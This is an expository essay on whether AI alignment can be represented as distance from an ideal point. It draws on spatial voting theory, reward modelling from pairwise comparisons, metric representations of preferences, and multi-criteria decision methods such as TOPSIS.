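# Can value alignment be represented as distance from a single ideal point?

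## What does it mean to represent values as distance from an ideal point?

The spatial model of politics treats a choice between policies as a choice between locations. If the only issue in an election is the rate of income tax, the possible rates form a line from 0 to 100 percent, and each voter has a favourite rate on that line. If a voter's favourite is 30 percent, and one party proposes 25 percent and another 40 percent, the model predicts that the voter supports the first party, because its proposal is 5 points from 30 and the other is 10 points away. It predicts that a voter whose favourite is 45 percent supports the second party, because 40 is closer to 45 than 25 is.

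AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms, have borrowed this picture. Some place a chatbot's possible answers in a space and look for the point that a given user likes best. Others place the AI system's own values in a space and measure how far they are from the values it ought to have. One of these uses of distance can succeed where another fails, so judging the idea depends largely on specifying what is placed in the space and what distance means there.

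### Points, distances and peaks

A person prefers x to y if, offered both, they would rather have x. Theorists usually assume that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A utility function represents such a ranking with numbers, giving higher numbers to better options. For the voter who wants a 30 percent tax, one such function is the negative of a proposal's distance from 30, which gives the 25 percent proposal −5 and the 40 percent proposal −10. Any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

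A metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two points. On the tax line, it is subtraction, ignoring the sign. In general, a metric is any rule whose distances are never negative, are zero only between a point and itself, are the same in both directions, and are never longer than a detour through a third point. A person's ideal point is the location they like best, and they judge every other option by its distance from that point. With two issues the line becomes a plane, and with more issues it becomes a higher-dimensional space. The usual metric in these spaces is straight-line distance. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, calls preferences based on this distance Euclidean, meaning that a person always prefers the closer of two options and likes options at equal distance equally. On a plane, options that a person likes equally form a circle around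 the ideal point.

Political theory often relies on a weaker condition. Preferences along a line are single-peaked if, of two options on the same side of the favourite, the person prefers the nearer one. The condition doesn't restrict how the person compares options on opposite sides. A voter whose favourite tax rate is 30 percent can have single-peaked preferences and still prefer 40 percent to 25, perhaps because they think starved public services are worse than high taxes. As Miller points out, two single-peaked voters with the same favourite can disagree about other options, whereas two Euclidean voters with the same ideal point rank every option the same way. The condition is more demanding for a group, whose preference profile (the list of everyone's rankings) is single-peaked only if one ordering of the options along a line makes every member's preferences single-peaked.

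Some preferences have no peak. For example, most people want more money and less pain. But people tend to prefer intermediate levels of temperature and risk, though they differ over which level. Whether moral preferences have a peak is an empirical question.

### From shops on a street to a map of preferences

The line entered economics with *Stability in Competition* (Hotelling, 1929), which models two shops on a street of evenly spread customers who pay to carry their purchases home. The shops crowd together, although customers would travel less in total if the shops stood a quarter of the way in from each end. Hotelling wrote that distance "is only a figurative term for a great congeries of qualities". Two cider merchants standing side by side compete in the same way if one sells a sweeter drink. Sourness replaces location, and a customer's displeasure at getting cider unlike the one they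 wanted replaces the carriage cost. The sourness a customer wants is already an ideal point. Hotelling also applied the model to politics, arguing that the Democratic Party moved towards the Republican position on tariffs because committed free-traders would still prefer it to its rival.

Duncan Black, a Glasgow economist, supplied the theory of preferences in 1948. As Aldrich (2023) recounts in *Duncan Black*, each member of Black's committee has one favourite alternative and likes the others less the further they lie from it. If members vote on proposals two at a time and anyone may propose anything, the median member's favourite beats every other option, which makes it a Condorcet winner. In 1951, Black and Newing tried to extend the result to two dimensions and found that such a winner is hard to get there.

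In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, Downs (1957) turned Hotelling's street into a left–right scale from 0 to 100. He explicitly assumed that all voters agree on the left-to-right order of the parties and that every voter has single-peaked preferences along it. Hotelling's convergence is then one of several possible outcomes. Parties that start at 25 and 75 both move towards 50 if most voters are near the centre, but they move apart if voters cluster near the two ends.

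Black, Hotelling and Downs assumed that positions lie on a line and worked out what followed. In his 1950 unfolding model, the psychologist Clyde Coombs instead started with only people's rankings and asked whether any line could have produced them. If four parties propose taxes of 10, 20, 30 and 50 percent, a voter whose ideal is 27 percent ranks them by distance, in the order 30, 20, 10, 50. Folding the line at 27 puts the parties in that same order. Unfolding reverses this, using many voters' rankings to find one line that could have produced them all.

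It can work because a line permits few rankings. A voter's ranking changes only where the ideal point crosses the midpoint between two parties. Four parties have six midpoints, which divide the line into seven stretches, so only seven of the 24 rankings can occur. No ideal point on the line ranks the parties at 10 and 50 both above the one at 30, so the line misrepresents the preferences of voters who report that ranking.

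Coombs's former student Amos Tversky (1992) reports in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs* that this programme was applied to subjects ranging from shades of grey to the severity of crimes. In one application, Coombs and the fertility researcher Lolagene Coombs studied how many sons and daughters people in many countries wanted. Ideal points fitted the answers better when the two axes were the number of children and the balance between the sexes than when they were the numbers of boys and girls. The choice of axes is therefore a substantive part of the model, even though both pairs describe the same families.

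Coombs also tried to explain why preferences have peaks. He proposed that as the amount of something grows, its benefits level off while its drawbacks escalate, so its net value first rises and then falls.

### How AI systems learn from comparisons

Developers of language models face a problem that Coombs would have recognised. They cannot write down everything they want from a model, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the standard procedure. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Developers collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, which is a learned utility function that gives each response a score r. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, under which the probability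 that a person picks response y over response y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73 percent, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Further training then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

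Bradley–Terry fitting on pairwise comparisons is still common, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes it as the typical way to build reward models from human feedback. Developers now use other signals as well. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists automatic checks, which suit mathematics and code, and rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses each criterion, and the results are combined into a single score. For tasks without automatic checks, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision.

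The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability, and a score has no natural zero. A score may also keep rising for as long as some feature of the answers keeps growing. An ideal-point model adds the assumption that scores fall with distance from one best location. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) combines the two by keeping the link from differences to probabilities but replacing the difference of scores with a difference of squared distances. Under this model, people choose almost at random between two answers that are about equally far from their ideal point, and more predictably as the difference grows.

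The standard procedure fits one score per response to the choices of many people. Halpern and colleagues observe that it therefore treats those people as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. A model with a separate ideal point for each person instead uses those disagreements to estimate how people's values differ.

### Three claims inside one question

On one reading, the claim is that a person's moral preferences can be represented as distances from that person's own ideal point. The points in the space are outcomes, described by whatever features matter morally. For instance, a person might think that a rich country should give 5 percent of its income in foreign aid, that 3 percent is stingy, and that 10 percent neglects duties at home. The claim is true of this person if, for any two outcomes, they always judge the one nearer their ideal to be better.

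The shared-space claim is that people's ideal points differ but lie on one map, where each option has the same position for everybody. Tversky attributes the force of Coombs's model to this assumption, because it limits which rankings can occur. In work on AI, the options are typically a system's outputs. Chen and colleagues, for example, place a language model's responses in a learned space and give each user their own point.

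The target claim equates an AI system's alignment with the distance between its value system (the values it holds and the priorities among them) and an alignment target (whatever its behaviour ought to match). Each point in the space represents a whole value system. *Value FULCRA* (2023) states the claim almost literally. It uses the ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory as dimensions, gives each response of a language model a coordinate of −1, 0 or 1 on every dimension, places the target in the same space and proposes to align the model by minimising the distance. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) projected the answers of many language models and the profiles of human survey respondents into one value space and measured the gap between them, comparing distributions instead of single points. It concludes that a model's values shift with context and are not a fixed personality,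 which makes an AI system's location less simple to define than the target claim suggests.

The one-person claim does not imply the shared-space claim. Suppose one person ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking fits on a line by itself, because we can place the options in that person's order and put the ideal point at the left end. No single line fits all three people, because each option is someone's last choice, and the middle of three options on a line is never last. A plane can fit all three, so the shared-space claim has little content unless it limits the number of dimensions.

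Conversely, whether a shared space implies the one-person claim depends on how strictly one reads "shared space". If everyone on the map ranks options by distance, the one-person claim holds for each of them. But a researcher can also use survey answers to draw a map of who resembles whom, and such a map is no evidence that anyone on it ranks options this way.

Of the three claims, the target claim is the most detached from how people rank outcomes. If an AI system's values and a target are each written as a list of ten numbers, we can always compute the distance between them, even if no one has ever ranked outcomes by distance. It must still be shown that a smaller distance means better alignment, and this would not follow even if people ranked outcomes perfectly by distance. For example, someone may rank aid budgets strictly by their distance from 5 percent but be unable to say whether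 an AI system that aims at 6 percent has values closer to theirs than one that aims at 5 percent but gives honesty less weight.

### Why the idea attracts

If alignment is a distance, developers can measure progress in a way that a list of principles doesn't allow. They can compare this month's system with last month's and calculate how much distance remains. They can also train the system directly to reduce that distance, as *Value FULCRA* proposes.

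A space also gives compromise a meaning. A tax of 32 percent lies between one of 25 percent and one of 40 percent, and people at either end can see that it concedes something to both. In a bare list of options, no option lies between two others. Miller says the spatial model captures the intuitions that policies can be near or far from one another and that intermediate ones always exist. Tversky saw a similar attraction in Coombs's version, which lets individuals differ as radically as they like while requiring them to share a common order.

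An ideal point also makes preferences easier to learn. Once the space and the metric are fixed, a Euclidean voter's ideal point determines all of that voter's preferences, so a learner only has to find one location. Sorting n objects by comparing them in pairs normally takes about n log₂ n comparisons, or roughly 10,000 for a thousand objects. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) shows that if the ranking reflects distance from a reference point in a known d-dimensional space, slightly more than d log n comparisons are enough on average, or some tens for a thousand objects on a plane. To get by with so few, the learner has to choose each comparison based on earlier answers, because with random choices it would need to ask about almost every pair.

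The model is economical because it rules out most rankings. Ten options can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, but at most 46 of those rankings are possible if the options sit at fixed points on a line and are ranked by distance from an ideal point. A learner that assumes a line will quickly settle on one of those 46, whether or not the person's actual ranking is among them.

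## Which preferences can be written as a distance at all?

When options sit at fixed points on a line, distance from an ideal point can produce few rankings of them, because their positions and the metric are set before anyone states a preference. If a researcher can instead choose the metric afterwards to suit the preference, almost any preference can be written as distance from an ideal point, so we learn almost nothing about a preference by writing it this way.

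### A metric for almost every preference

Take a person whose preferences have a utility function U with a unique maximum at x\*. Define the loss of an option as the amount by which its utility falls short of the best:

$$L(x) = U(x^*) - U(x)$$

The loss is zero at x\* and positive everywhere else. Now let the distance between two different options be the sum of their losses, and let every option be at distance zero from itself:

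$$d(x,y) = L(x) + L(y) \ \text{ for } x \neq y, \qquad d(x,x) = 0$$

This rule is a metric. It never gives a negative distance, because losses are never negative. Two different options are never at distance zero, because at least one of them is not x\* and so has a positive loss. The sum is the same in either order. A detour through a third option z has length L(x) + 2L(z) + L(y), which is at least L(x) + L(y). Since x\* has zero loss, the distance from x to x\* is L(x), so ranking options by their closeness to x\* gives the original ranking.

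A voter might like a tax rate of 30 percent best and 70 percent second best, and put 31 percent far below both. If the voter's utilities for these rates are 10, 9 and 2, and we measure distance from the ideal as lost utility, then 70 percent is at distance 1 and 31 percent is at distance 8. The definition of a metric allows this, even though these distances are unrelated to the numerical gaps between the tax rates. The claim that someone's values are distances from an ideal point is therefore informative only if the metric is based on something other than the preferences it is meant to explain.

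### What no metric can express

Some preferences cannot be written as distance from an ideal point under any metric. Distances are real numbers, so any two are either equal or one is larger, and these comparisons never form a cycle. This rules out incomplete preferences, in which a person neither ranks two options nor considers them equally good, and cyclic preferences, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

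An ideal point must also exist and be unique. Someone who always wants more money has no favourite sum, and someone with two equally good favourites has no single option at distance zero. We can handle the first case formally by adding an imaginary sum called "infinity" and placing each real sum x at distance e⁻ˣ from it. Larger sums are then nearer to the ideal, but nobody could choose the ideal itself.

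Some preferences are complete and transitive and have a unique best option, yet cannot be represented as distance from an ideal point. Suppose options differ in safety and helpfulness, each at any level from 0 to 1, and a person ranks them by safety, using helpfulness only to break ties. If a utility function represented this ranking, then for each safety level s, the utilities of (s, 0) and (s, 1) would be the endpoints of an interval. Intervals for different safety levels could not overlap, because every safer option must have higher utility than every less safe one. Each interval would contain a rational number, so each safety level would have a different rational number. This is impossible because the rational numbers can be listed in a sequence, but the levels between 0 and 1 cannot. Distance from an ideal point would provide a utility function, so no metric can represent the ranking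 either. The argument requires a continuum of safety levels. With finitely many options, every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function.

### Fixing the metric and the positions

Even a modest requirement on the metric rules out some preferences. Under the metric built from losses, any option x other than the ideal is at least L(x) away from every other option, however similar the two are. If we instead require that a small change to an option moves it only a small distance, then distance from the ideal is a continuous function of the option. Border (2019), in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, notes that a preference with a continuous utility function is continuous, so someone who strictly prefers x to y also prefers anything similar enough to x over anything similar enough to y.

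An absolute objection to lying can violate this condition. A person might like an honest, fully helpful answer best but prefer a useless honest answer to any answer that contains a lie. Fully helpful answers with smaller and smaller lies get arbitrarily close to the best answer, but the person still ranks them all below the useless honest one. No metric that respects similarity between answers can represent these preferences, though the metric built from losses can.

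We also need to fix the positions of the options, because any one person's ranking fits on a line if we can place the options freely. Bulteau and Chen (2022), in *2-Dimensional Euclidean Preferences*, cite the general result that straight-line distance in d dimensions can reproduce any rankings of any number of options by d voters, and any rankings of d + 1 options by any number of voters. Zeitlin and Coupette (2026), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, extended this to a family of metrics that also includes city-block distance, the sum of the differences on each issue. Choosing a metric therefore rules out no ranking by a single person unless the positions come from an outside source, such as actual tax rates or legislators' voting records.

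### What straight-line distance adds

Suppose a voter wants a government to spend 20 percent of its budget on health and 10 percent on education, and has Euclidean preferences, so equally good budgets lie on a circle around (20, 10). Spending 24 percent on health is then exactly as bad as spending 16 percent, or as missing the education target by four points. Changing the weights or units of the axes changes how an error on one issue compares with an error on the other, but overspending on an issue remains as bad as underspending on it by the same amount.

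A person with ideal point p prefers x to y when ‖p − x‖² is smaller than ‖p − y‖². If we expand both sides, the term ‖p‖² cancels and leaves

$$2\,p\cdot(y - x) < \|y\|^2 - \|x\|^2$$

The boundary is a straight line in the plane, or a flat surface in higher dimensions. It crosses the segment from x to y at a right angle at its midpoint, and separates the locations nearer x from those nearer y. One choice between x and y therefore shows which side of the boundary a person's ideal point is on. It also follows that if two people prefer x to y, so does everyone whose ideal point lies on the segment between theirs.

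That last property does much of the work in Azrieli (2009), in *An axiomatic foundation for multidimensional spatial models of elections*. Azrieli supposes that we know how a voter at every possible ideal point, in a space of two or more dimensions, ranks a set of candidates. If the rankings have this in-between property, are complete and transitive, vary continuously with the ideal point and are diverse enough, then each candidate i has a position xᵢ and a score vᵢ such that a voter with ideal point y ranks the candidates by

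$$v_i - \|x_i - y\|^2$$

City-block distance generally lacks the in-between property. Suppose candidate A is at (0, 0) and candidate B is at (20, 10). A voter at (14, 0) is 14 from A and 16 from B, and a voter at (4, 30) is 34 from A and 36 from B, so both are nearer to A. The voter halfway between them, at (9, 15), is nearer to B, at a distance of 16 compared with 24 from A.

Azrieli describes the theorem as "good news" for the spatial model, because its conditions are fairly natural. But the representation they yield includes the score vᵢ as well as distance. This score is the candidate's valence, a quality such as competence or charisma that every voter wants more of. One can always choose positions that make valence unnecessary when there are two or three candidates, but not always when there are more. Azrieli knew of no natural extra condition that would remove it.

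In *Spherical Preferences*, Chambers and Echenique (2019) consider a person choosing between two changes to the status quo, and require that adding a further change at right angles to both never reverses the choice. In three or more dimensions, a complete, transitive and continuous preference meets this requirement only if the person ranks options in one of three ways: by closeness to an ideal point, by distance from a worst point (as residents might with a waste dump), or by a weighted sum of the features, where the weights may be negative. If the person also always prefers a mixture of two different options to the worse of the two, only ranking by closeness to an ideal point remains possible.

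The requirement is demanding because it applies to diagonal changes as well as changes along the axes. It implies that preferences are separable, meaning that the best level of one value does not depend on the levels of the others, and that they stay separable if we rotate the axes. Many reasonable preferences are not separable even before any rotation. For example, someone may want strict oversight for a powerful AI system and light oversight for a weak one. On a map with power on one axis and oversight on the other, the first preference puts the ideal point nearer the strict end and the second puts it nearer the light end. No single point can satisfy both, so this person's preferences are not Euclidean on that map.

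Milyo (2000), in *Logical Deficiencies in Spatial Models*, argues that separable preferences over policies are inconsistent with the usual assumptions about how individuals maximise utility. Separability can fail in a public budget, for example, because money spent on hospitals is not available for schools, so the amount someone wants to spend on schools may depend on what the hospitals cost.

### Star-shaped preferences

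A weaker condition keeps the ideal point but doesn't require circular indifference curves. Preferences are star-shaped if moving from any option straight towards the ideal point is an improvement. A voter with star-shaped preferences and an ideal budget of (20, 10) must prefer (24, 12) to (28, 14), because (24, 12) lies halfway between (28, 14) and the ideal. The condition doesn't determine whether the voter prefers (24, 12) to (20, 7), which lies in another direction from the ideal.

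On a single line, a person's preferences are star-shaped exactly when they have a single peak. In higher dimensions, Miller requires a single peak along every straight line, including lines that miss the ideal point, which is a stronger condition than being star-shaped. City-block preferences are star-shaped but fail this condition. With the same ideal budget, every point on the diagonal from (24, 10) to (20, 14) has a city-block distance of 4, so that stretch has no single peak.

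If a preference is star-shaped, a half-measure is never worse than no change. Some preferences don't fit this. Someone might want all drivers in a country to keep to the right, think it nearly as good if all of them keep to the left, and dread any mixture. The metric built from losses can represent this preference, even though it is not star-shaped on the line from 0 to 100 percent of drivers keeping to the right.

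If a person's preferences are star-shaped, each change that moves an AI system straight towards that person's ideal is an improvement in their eyes. But star-shapedness alone gives a developer no way to compare two systems that approach the ideal from different directions, which a single number for distance is supposed to allow.

### Values of which more is always better

A patient may always prefer a treatment that is more effective and less painful. The simplest model of such preferences is a linear utility function w·x, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. This function has no maximum unless something limits the options, so it has no ideal point, but it is the limit of a sequence of ideal-point preferences.

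Place the ideal point at tw, which lies in the direction of the weights w, at a distance that grows with t. The negative squared distance from an option x is

$$-\|x - tw\|^2 = -\|x\|^2 + 2t\,w\cdot x - t^2\|w\|^2$$

The last term is the same for every option, so we can drop it. Dividing the rest by 2t, a positive number, does not change the ranking either, and leaves

$$w\cdot x - \frac{\|x\|^2}{2t}$$

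As t grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only w·x. Geometrically, the circles around the ideal point become so large that their arcs through the available options are almost straight.

For example, let the weights be (2, 1). The option (5, 0) has a linear utility of 10 and (3, 3) has a utility of 9. With t = 3, the ideal point is (6, 3), which is nearer to (3, 3), so the two models rank the options differently. With t = 4, it is (8, 4), which is slightly nearer to (5, 0), and the two rankings of this pair match for all larger t. If two options have the same linear utility, however, the one with the smaller ‖x‖ is still nearer to the ideal point at any finite t.

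This makes a very distant ideal point hard to locate from choices. If all the options a person has compared lie in a small region, doubling the distance to that point changes almost none of the predicted choices. The data can show which direction the person wants to go without showing where, or whether, they would want to stop.

In one common case, when ‖x‖ is the same for every option, the two models give the same ranking without taking a limit. The term that separates them in the expansion above is then a constant, so ranking by w·x is the same as ranking by distance from w. Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) point out in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* that deep learning systems usually compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users or items, by the angle between them, and that for embeddings of equal length this gives the same order as straight-line distance.

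A person can want more of everything and still care less about each further unit, as most people do about money. Such preferences aren't linear, so a weighted sum doesn't fit them exactly, and neither does a circle. An ideal point placed beyond the available options can approximate them, since utility rises more and more slowly toward the peak, but past the peak the model wrongly predicts that more is worse.

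Peaked and unpeaked values can also occur together. Azrieli interprets valence as an extra dimension on which every voter's ideal point lies at infinity. Similarly, a reader might want a chatbot's answers to be of moderate length but as accurate as possible.

### Do people's choices fit?

Zeitlin and Coupette cite a growing body of work finding that straight-line distance in a few dimensions fits preferences poorly, even in politics. In one of these papers, *Utility Representations of Risk Neutral Preferences in Multiple Dimensions*, Eguia (2009) considers a person who is risk neutral on each side of the ideal point, meaning they care only about the average result of a gamble there. Eguia shows that this person's utility falls in proportion to city-block distance, not straight-line distance.

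Suppose the ideal is at (0, 0) and a person must choose between the certain outcome (3, 4) and an even chance of (6, 0) or (0, 8), which has the same average. The gamble's average distance from the ideal is 7, whether measured in city blocks or in a straight line. The certain outcome is also at city-block distance 7, but its straight-line distance is only 5. A utility that falls with straight-line distance therefore favours the safe compromise, even for a person who is indifferent to risk on each issue separately. City-block distance also matches empirical research on how people perceive similarity better than many smooth alternatives do, according to *Spatial Models, Cognitive Metrics, and Majority Rule Equilibria* (2009).

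Eguia later treated the metric as something to discover. *Foundations of spatial preferences* (Eguia, 2011) gives conditions under which one can place objects in a space so that a person's utility follows city-block distance, squared straight-line distance or a related measure. *On the spatial representation of preference profiles* (Eguia, 2013) proposes a test for estimating from data which of these measures fits.

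Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, tested the spatial model using surveys of Americans who voted for a president, a senator and a House representative on the same day in 2000, 2004 or 2008. The candidates' positions came from a two-dimensional map based on voting records in Congress, with one axis for economic conservatism and one for social issues. Each two-candidate race divides the map with a straight line. Three such lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight ways to vote in three races, so at least one combination of votes is impossible for a voter who always picks the nearer candidate.

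Too many voters chose combinations that the model rules out. Henry and Mourifié then allowed each voter a personal metric, with ellipses in place of circles, so that voters could weight and combine the two issues differently. For candidates who had never held office, they used whichever comparable candidate's position suited the model best. They still rejected the model at the 99 percent level in all three years.

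Adding a valence term made the model consistent with the votes. In the combined data, the smallest valence term that achieved this was about as large as the average squared distance between two Democratic candidates, or about a quarter of the average squared distance between a Democrat and a Republican. The minimum term needed fell by half between 2000 and 2008.

These results count against distance as a complete account of how people vote, but less clearly against ideal points for policies. The test assumes that voters place the candidates where the congressional map does. A voter who misjudges an obscure House candidate's position can cast a combination of votes that the distance model rules out, even while ranking the policies themselves by distance. Voters also judge candidates as people as well as by their programmes. Someone who crosses party lines for a more competent senator may have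 an ideal policy and still care about competence, which has no ideal level.

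## How do trade-offs between values depend on the distance chosen?

When Henry and Mourifié gave voters ellipses in place of circles, they used a weighted distance, in which an error on one issue can count for more than an equal error on another. If x is an option and a is the ideal point, the squared weighted distance between them is

$$(x-a)^{\mathsf T}\,W\,(x-a)$$

where W is a square table of weights. For two values, this is

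$$w_{11}(x_1-a_1)^2 + w_{22}(x_2-a_2)^2 + 2w_{12}(x_1-a_1)(x_2-a_2)$$

### Priorities and interactions

The diagonal entries of W, w₁₁ and w₂₂, determine how much each value counts. If w₁₁ is 4 and w₂₂ is 1, missing the ideal by one unit on the first value is as bad as missing it by two units on the second. The off-diagonal entry w₁₂ makes the harm from an error on one value depend on the error on the other. The rule is a metric only if W is symmetric and puts every option except the ideal at a positive distance. With two values, this requires both diagonal entries to be positive and w₁₂² to be less than w₁₁w₂₂.

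Suppose an author wants comments on a manuscript and rates their candour c and kindness k from 0 to 10. The author's ideal is 6 on both, the diagonal entries are 1 and the off-diagonal entry is −0.5. The squared distance is then

$$(c-6)^2 + (k-6)^2 - (c-6)(k-6)$$

If we hold kindness fixed and look for the candour that makes this smallest, we get

$$c^* = 6 + \tfrac{1}{2}(k-6)$$

The author wants a candour of 7 from a reviewer whose kindness is 8, but only 4 from a harsh reviewer whose kindness is 2. When kindness is 2, a candour of 4 gives a squared distance of 12 and a candour of 6 gives 16, so the author prefers comments that miss the ideal on both values to comments that miss it only on kindness. If the off-diagonal entry were zero, the best candour would be 6 at every level of kindness.

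If the metric has an off-diagonal entry, an ideal point can also represent the preferences of the person who wants stricter oversight for more powerful AI systems. However, this only works when the best level of one value changes linearly with the level of the other.

There is evidence that voters' preferences interact in this way. Stoetzer and Zittlau, in *Multidimensional spatial voting with non-separable preferences*, estimated W from votes in Dutch, American and German elections. In all three countries, how much voters minded a party's position on economic issues depended on its position on social and cultural ones. Simulated elections with 1,000 voters and four parties showed that leaving out this interaction can make estimates of how much voters care about each issue biased or unreliable.

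Choosing W amounts to choosing axes, because any weighted distance of this kind becomes ordinary straight-line distance after a suitable change of coordinates. The Coombses' study of family preferences is an example. Suppose a couple gives weight α to errors in the total number of children and weight β to errors in the balance between boys and girls, with no interaction between the two. If u and v are the errors in the numbers of boys and girls, the squared distance is

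$$\alpha(u+v)^2 + \beta(u-v)^2 = (\alpha+\beta)(u^2+v^2) + 2(\alpha-\beta)uv$$

On axes for boys and girls, the off-diagonal entry is therefore α − β. If the couple cares more about the total than the balance, this entry is positive, and having an extra boy reduces the number of girls they want.

### Adding up shortfalls

Weights don't settle how to combine errors on different values into one distance. The Lp distances are a family of rules for doing this. With equal weights, they have the form

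$$L_p(x,a) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i-a_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where p is at least 1. L1 is city-block distance, the plain sum of the errors, and L2 is straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest error increasingly determines the result, and in the limit L∞ is simply the largest error.

Suppose the author receives two sets of comments. Comments A are as kind as the author wants but fall 5 points short on candour. Comments B fall 3 points short on both kindness and candour.

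| | Candour shortfall | Kindness shortfall | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.24 | 3 |

A is nearer to the ideal under L1, and B is nearer under L2 and L∞. The order reverses at p ≈ 1.36.

The choice of distance determines how far a gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Under L1, a point of candour always makes up for a point of kindness, however large either shortfall is. Under L2, a one-point improvement counts for more when the shortfall is large. Reducing a shortfall from 5 to 4 lowers the squared distance by 9, while reducing it from 1 to 0 lowers it by only 1. L∞ allows no compensation, as Luque, Ruiz and colleagues point out in *On the Use of the Lp Distance in Reference Point-based Approaches*. If candour is 5 points short and that is the largest shortfall, making the comments kinder does not reduce the distance.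 Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, use the same family of distances to combine several people's judgements, and associate L1 with Bentham's utilitarianism and L∞ with Rawls's concern for the worst off.

The ranking also depends on units. If the author grades candour out of 5 instead of 10, the candour shortfalls halve, to 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. The L2 distances become 2.5 and 3.35, so A is now nearer. An interaction between the two values can also make A nearer. On the original scales, an off-diagonal entry of +0.5 gives A a squared distance of 25 and B one of 27. Tax rates and budget shares are at least measured in percentages, but candour and kindness have no natural units, and nothing in the comments determines how many points of one equal a point of the other.

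Choosing a metric therefore means making a moral judgement about trade-offs. Anyone who applies L2 to the two ten-point scales has already decided that two moderate failings are better than one large one.

An analyst can instead infer the metric from a person's choices, so that it records judgements the person has made and extends them to new cases. But many metrics fit a single choice. A person who picks A over B might be using L1, or might be using L2 and counting candour at half weight. To tell these apart, the analyst could ask the person to choose between B and comments that are fully candid but fall 5 points short on kindness. Under L1, the unkind comments are closer to the ideal, at a distance of 5 against 6 for B. Under L2 with candour at half weight, B is closer, at 3.35 against 5. Thorburn and colleagues cite four works which suggest that L1 may suit spatial models of preference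 better than L2. This evidence is about how people weigh shortfalls and doesn't settle how they ought to.

### Ideal points in decision analysis

Decision analysts have long ranked options by their closeness to an ideal. *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004) traces the idea to compromise programming, a method associated with the economist Milan Zeleny. The analyst combines the best score on every criterion into one ideal. Usually no available option reaches it, so the analyst looks for the nearest one.

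Sometimes the ideal is impossible even in principle. *Assessing temporal complementarity between three variable energy sources* (2019) uses the method to judge how well energy sources make up for one another's shortfalls. Its ideal is a correlation of −1 between every pair, so that one source always rises as another falls. Three sources can't achieve this, because if the first moves against the second and the second against the third, the first and third move together. The nearest option can still be worth finding, but it may not resemble the ideal.

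To remove the units, compromise programming divides each shortfall by the full range from best to worst:

$$L_p(x) = \left[\sum_i w_i^p \left(\frac{f_i^{\text{best}} - f_i(x)}{f_i^{\text{best}} - f_i^{\text{worst}}}\right)^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here fᵢ(x) is the option's score on criterion i, and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. Every normalised shortfall lies between 0 and 1, whatever the original scale.

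The analyst still has to decide what counts as the worst score. If it is the worst score among the available options, adding an option can reverse the order of two others. With only A and B available, the largest shortfalls are 5 on candour and 3 on kindness. Dividing by these turns A into (1, 0) and B into (0.6, 1). With equal weights, A is nearer to the ideal under L2, at a distance of 1 compared with 1.17 for B. A third option, comments C, falls 5 points short on candour and 10 on kindness. C is worse than B on both values, so nobody would choose it, but adding it raises the largest shortfall on kindness to 10. B then becomes (0.6, 0.3), at a distance of 0.67, while A stays at 1, so B is now nearer to the ideal.

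This reversal happens because the weights stay the same when the ranges change. Equal weights originally meant that 5 points of candour were worth 3 points of kindness. After C is added, they mean that 5 points of candour are worth 10 points of kindness, although the author has not changed their mind. The analyst could avoid the reversal by asking for new weights, but the author would then have to judge the trade-off again.

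TOPSIS, which Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981, is one of the best-known methods of this kind. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, set out its steps. The analyst lists every option's score on every criterion, divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores on that criterion, and multiplies the result by the criterion's weight. The best value on each criterion goes into a positive ideal and the worst into a negative ideal. If d⁺ and d⁻ are an option's straight-line distances from these two points, its final score is

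$$S = \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

and options with higher scores rank higher. TOPSIS thus rewards distance from the worst point as well as closeness to the best, so an option can outrank another that lies nearer the ideal.

Both the normalisation and the two ideals depend on which options are available. Costa and colleagues give an example with ten options, scored on performance, quality, sustainability and maturity. Option A4 scores 80, 72, 99 and 90, and option A7 scores 76, 68, 98 and 105. Their software normalises by the range from worst to best, and ranks A4 above A7, by 0.637 to 0.618. The last-placed option, A8, scores 41 on maturity, where the next lowest score is 70. If we remove A8 and recalculate, A7 overtakes A4, by 0.490 to 0.487. Removing A8 narrows the range for maturity, so A7's main advantage, its 15-point lead in maturity, grows from 19 to 31 percent of that range. The range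 for performance, where A4 leads, stays the same.

One remedy is to fix the scales and the ideals in advance, for instance by treating 0 and 10 as the worst and best scores regardless of the options available. Costa and colleagues object that analysts often don't know the limits of a criterion, and that limits far beyond the real options also distort the distances. In their example, grades could run from 0 to 100 but actually fall between 15 and 40, so 35 is a high grade.

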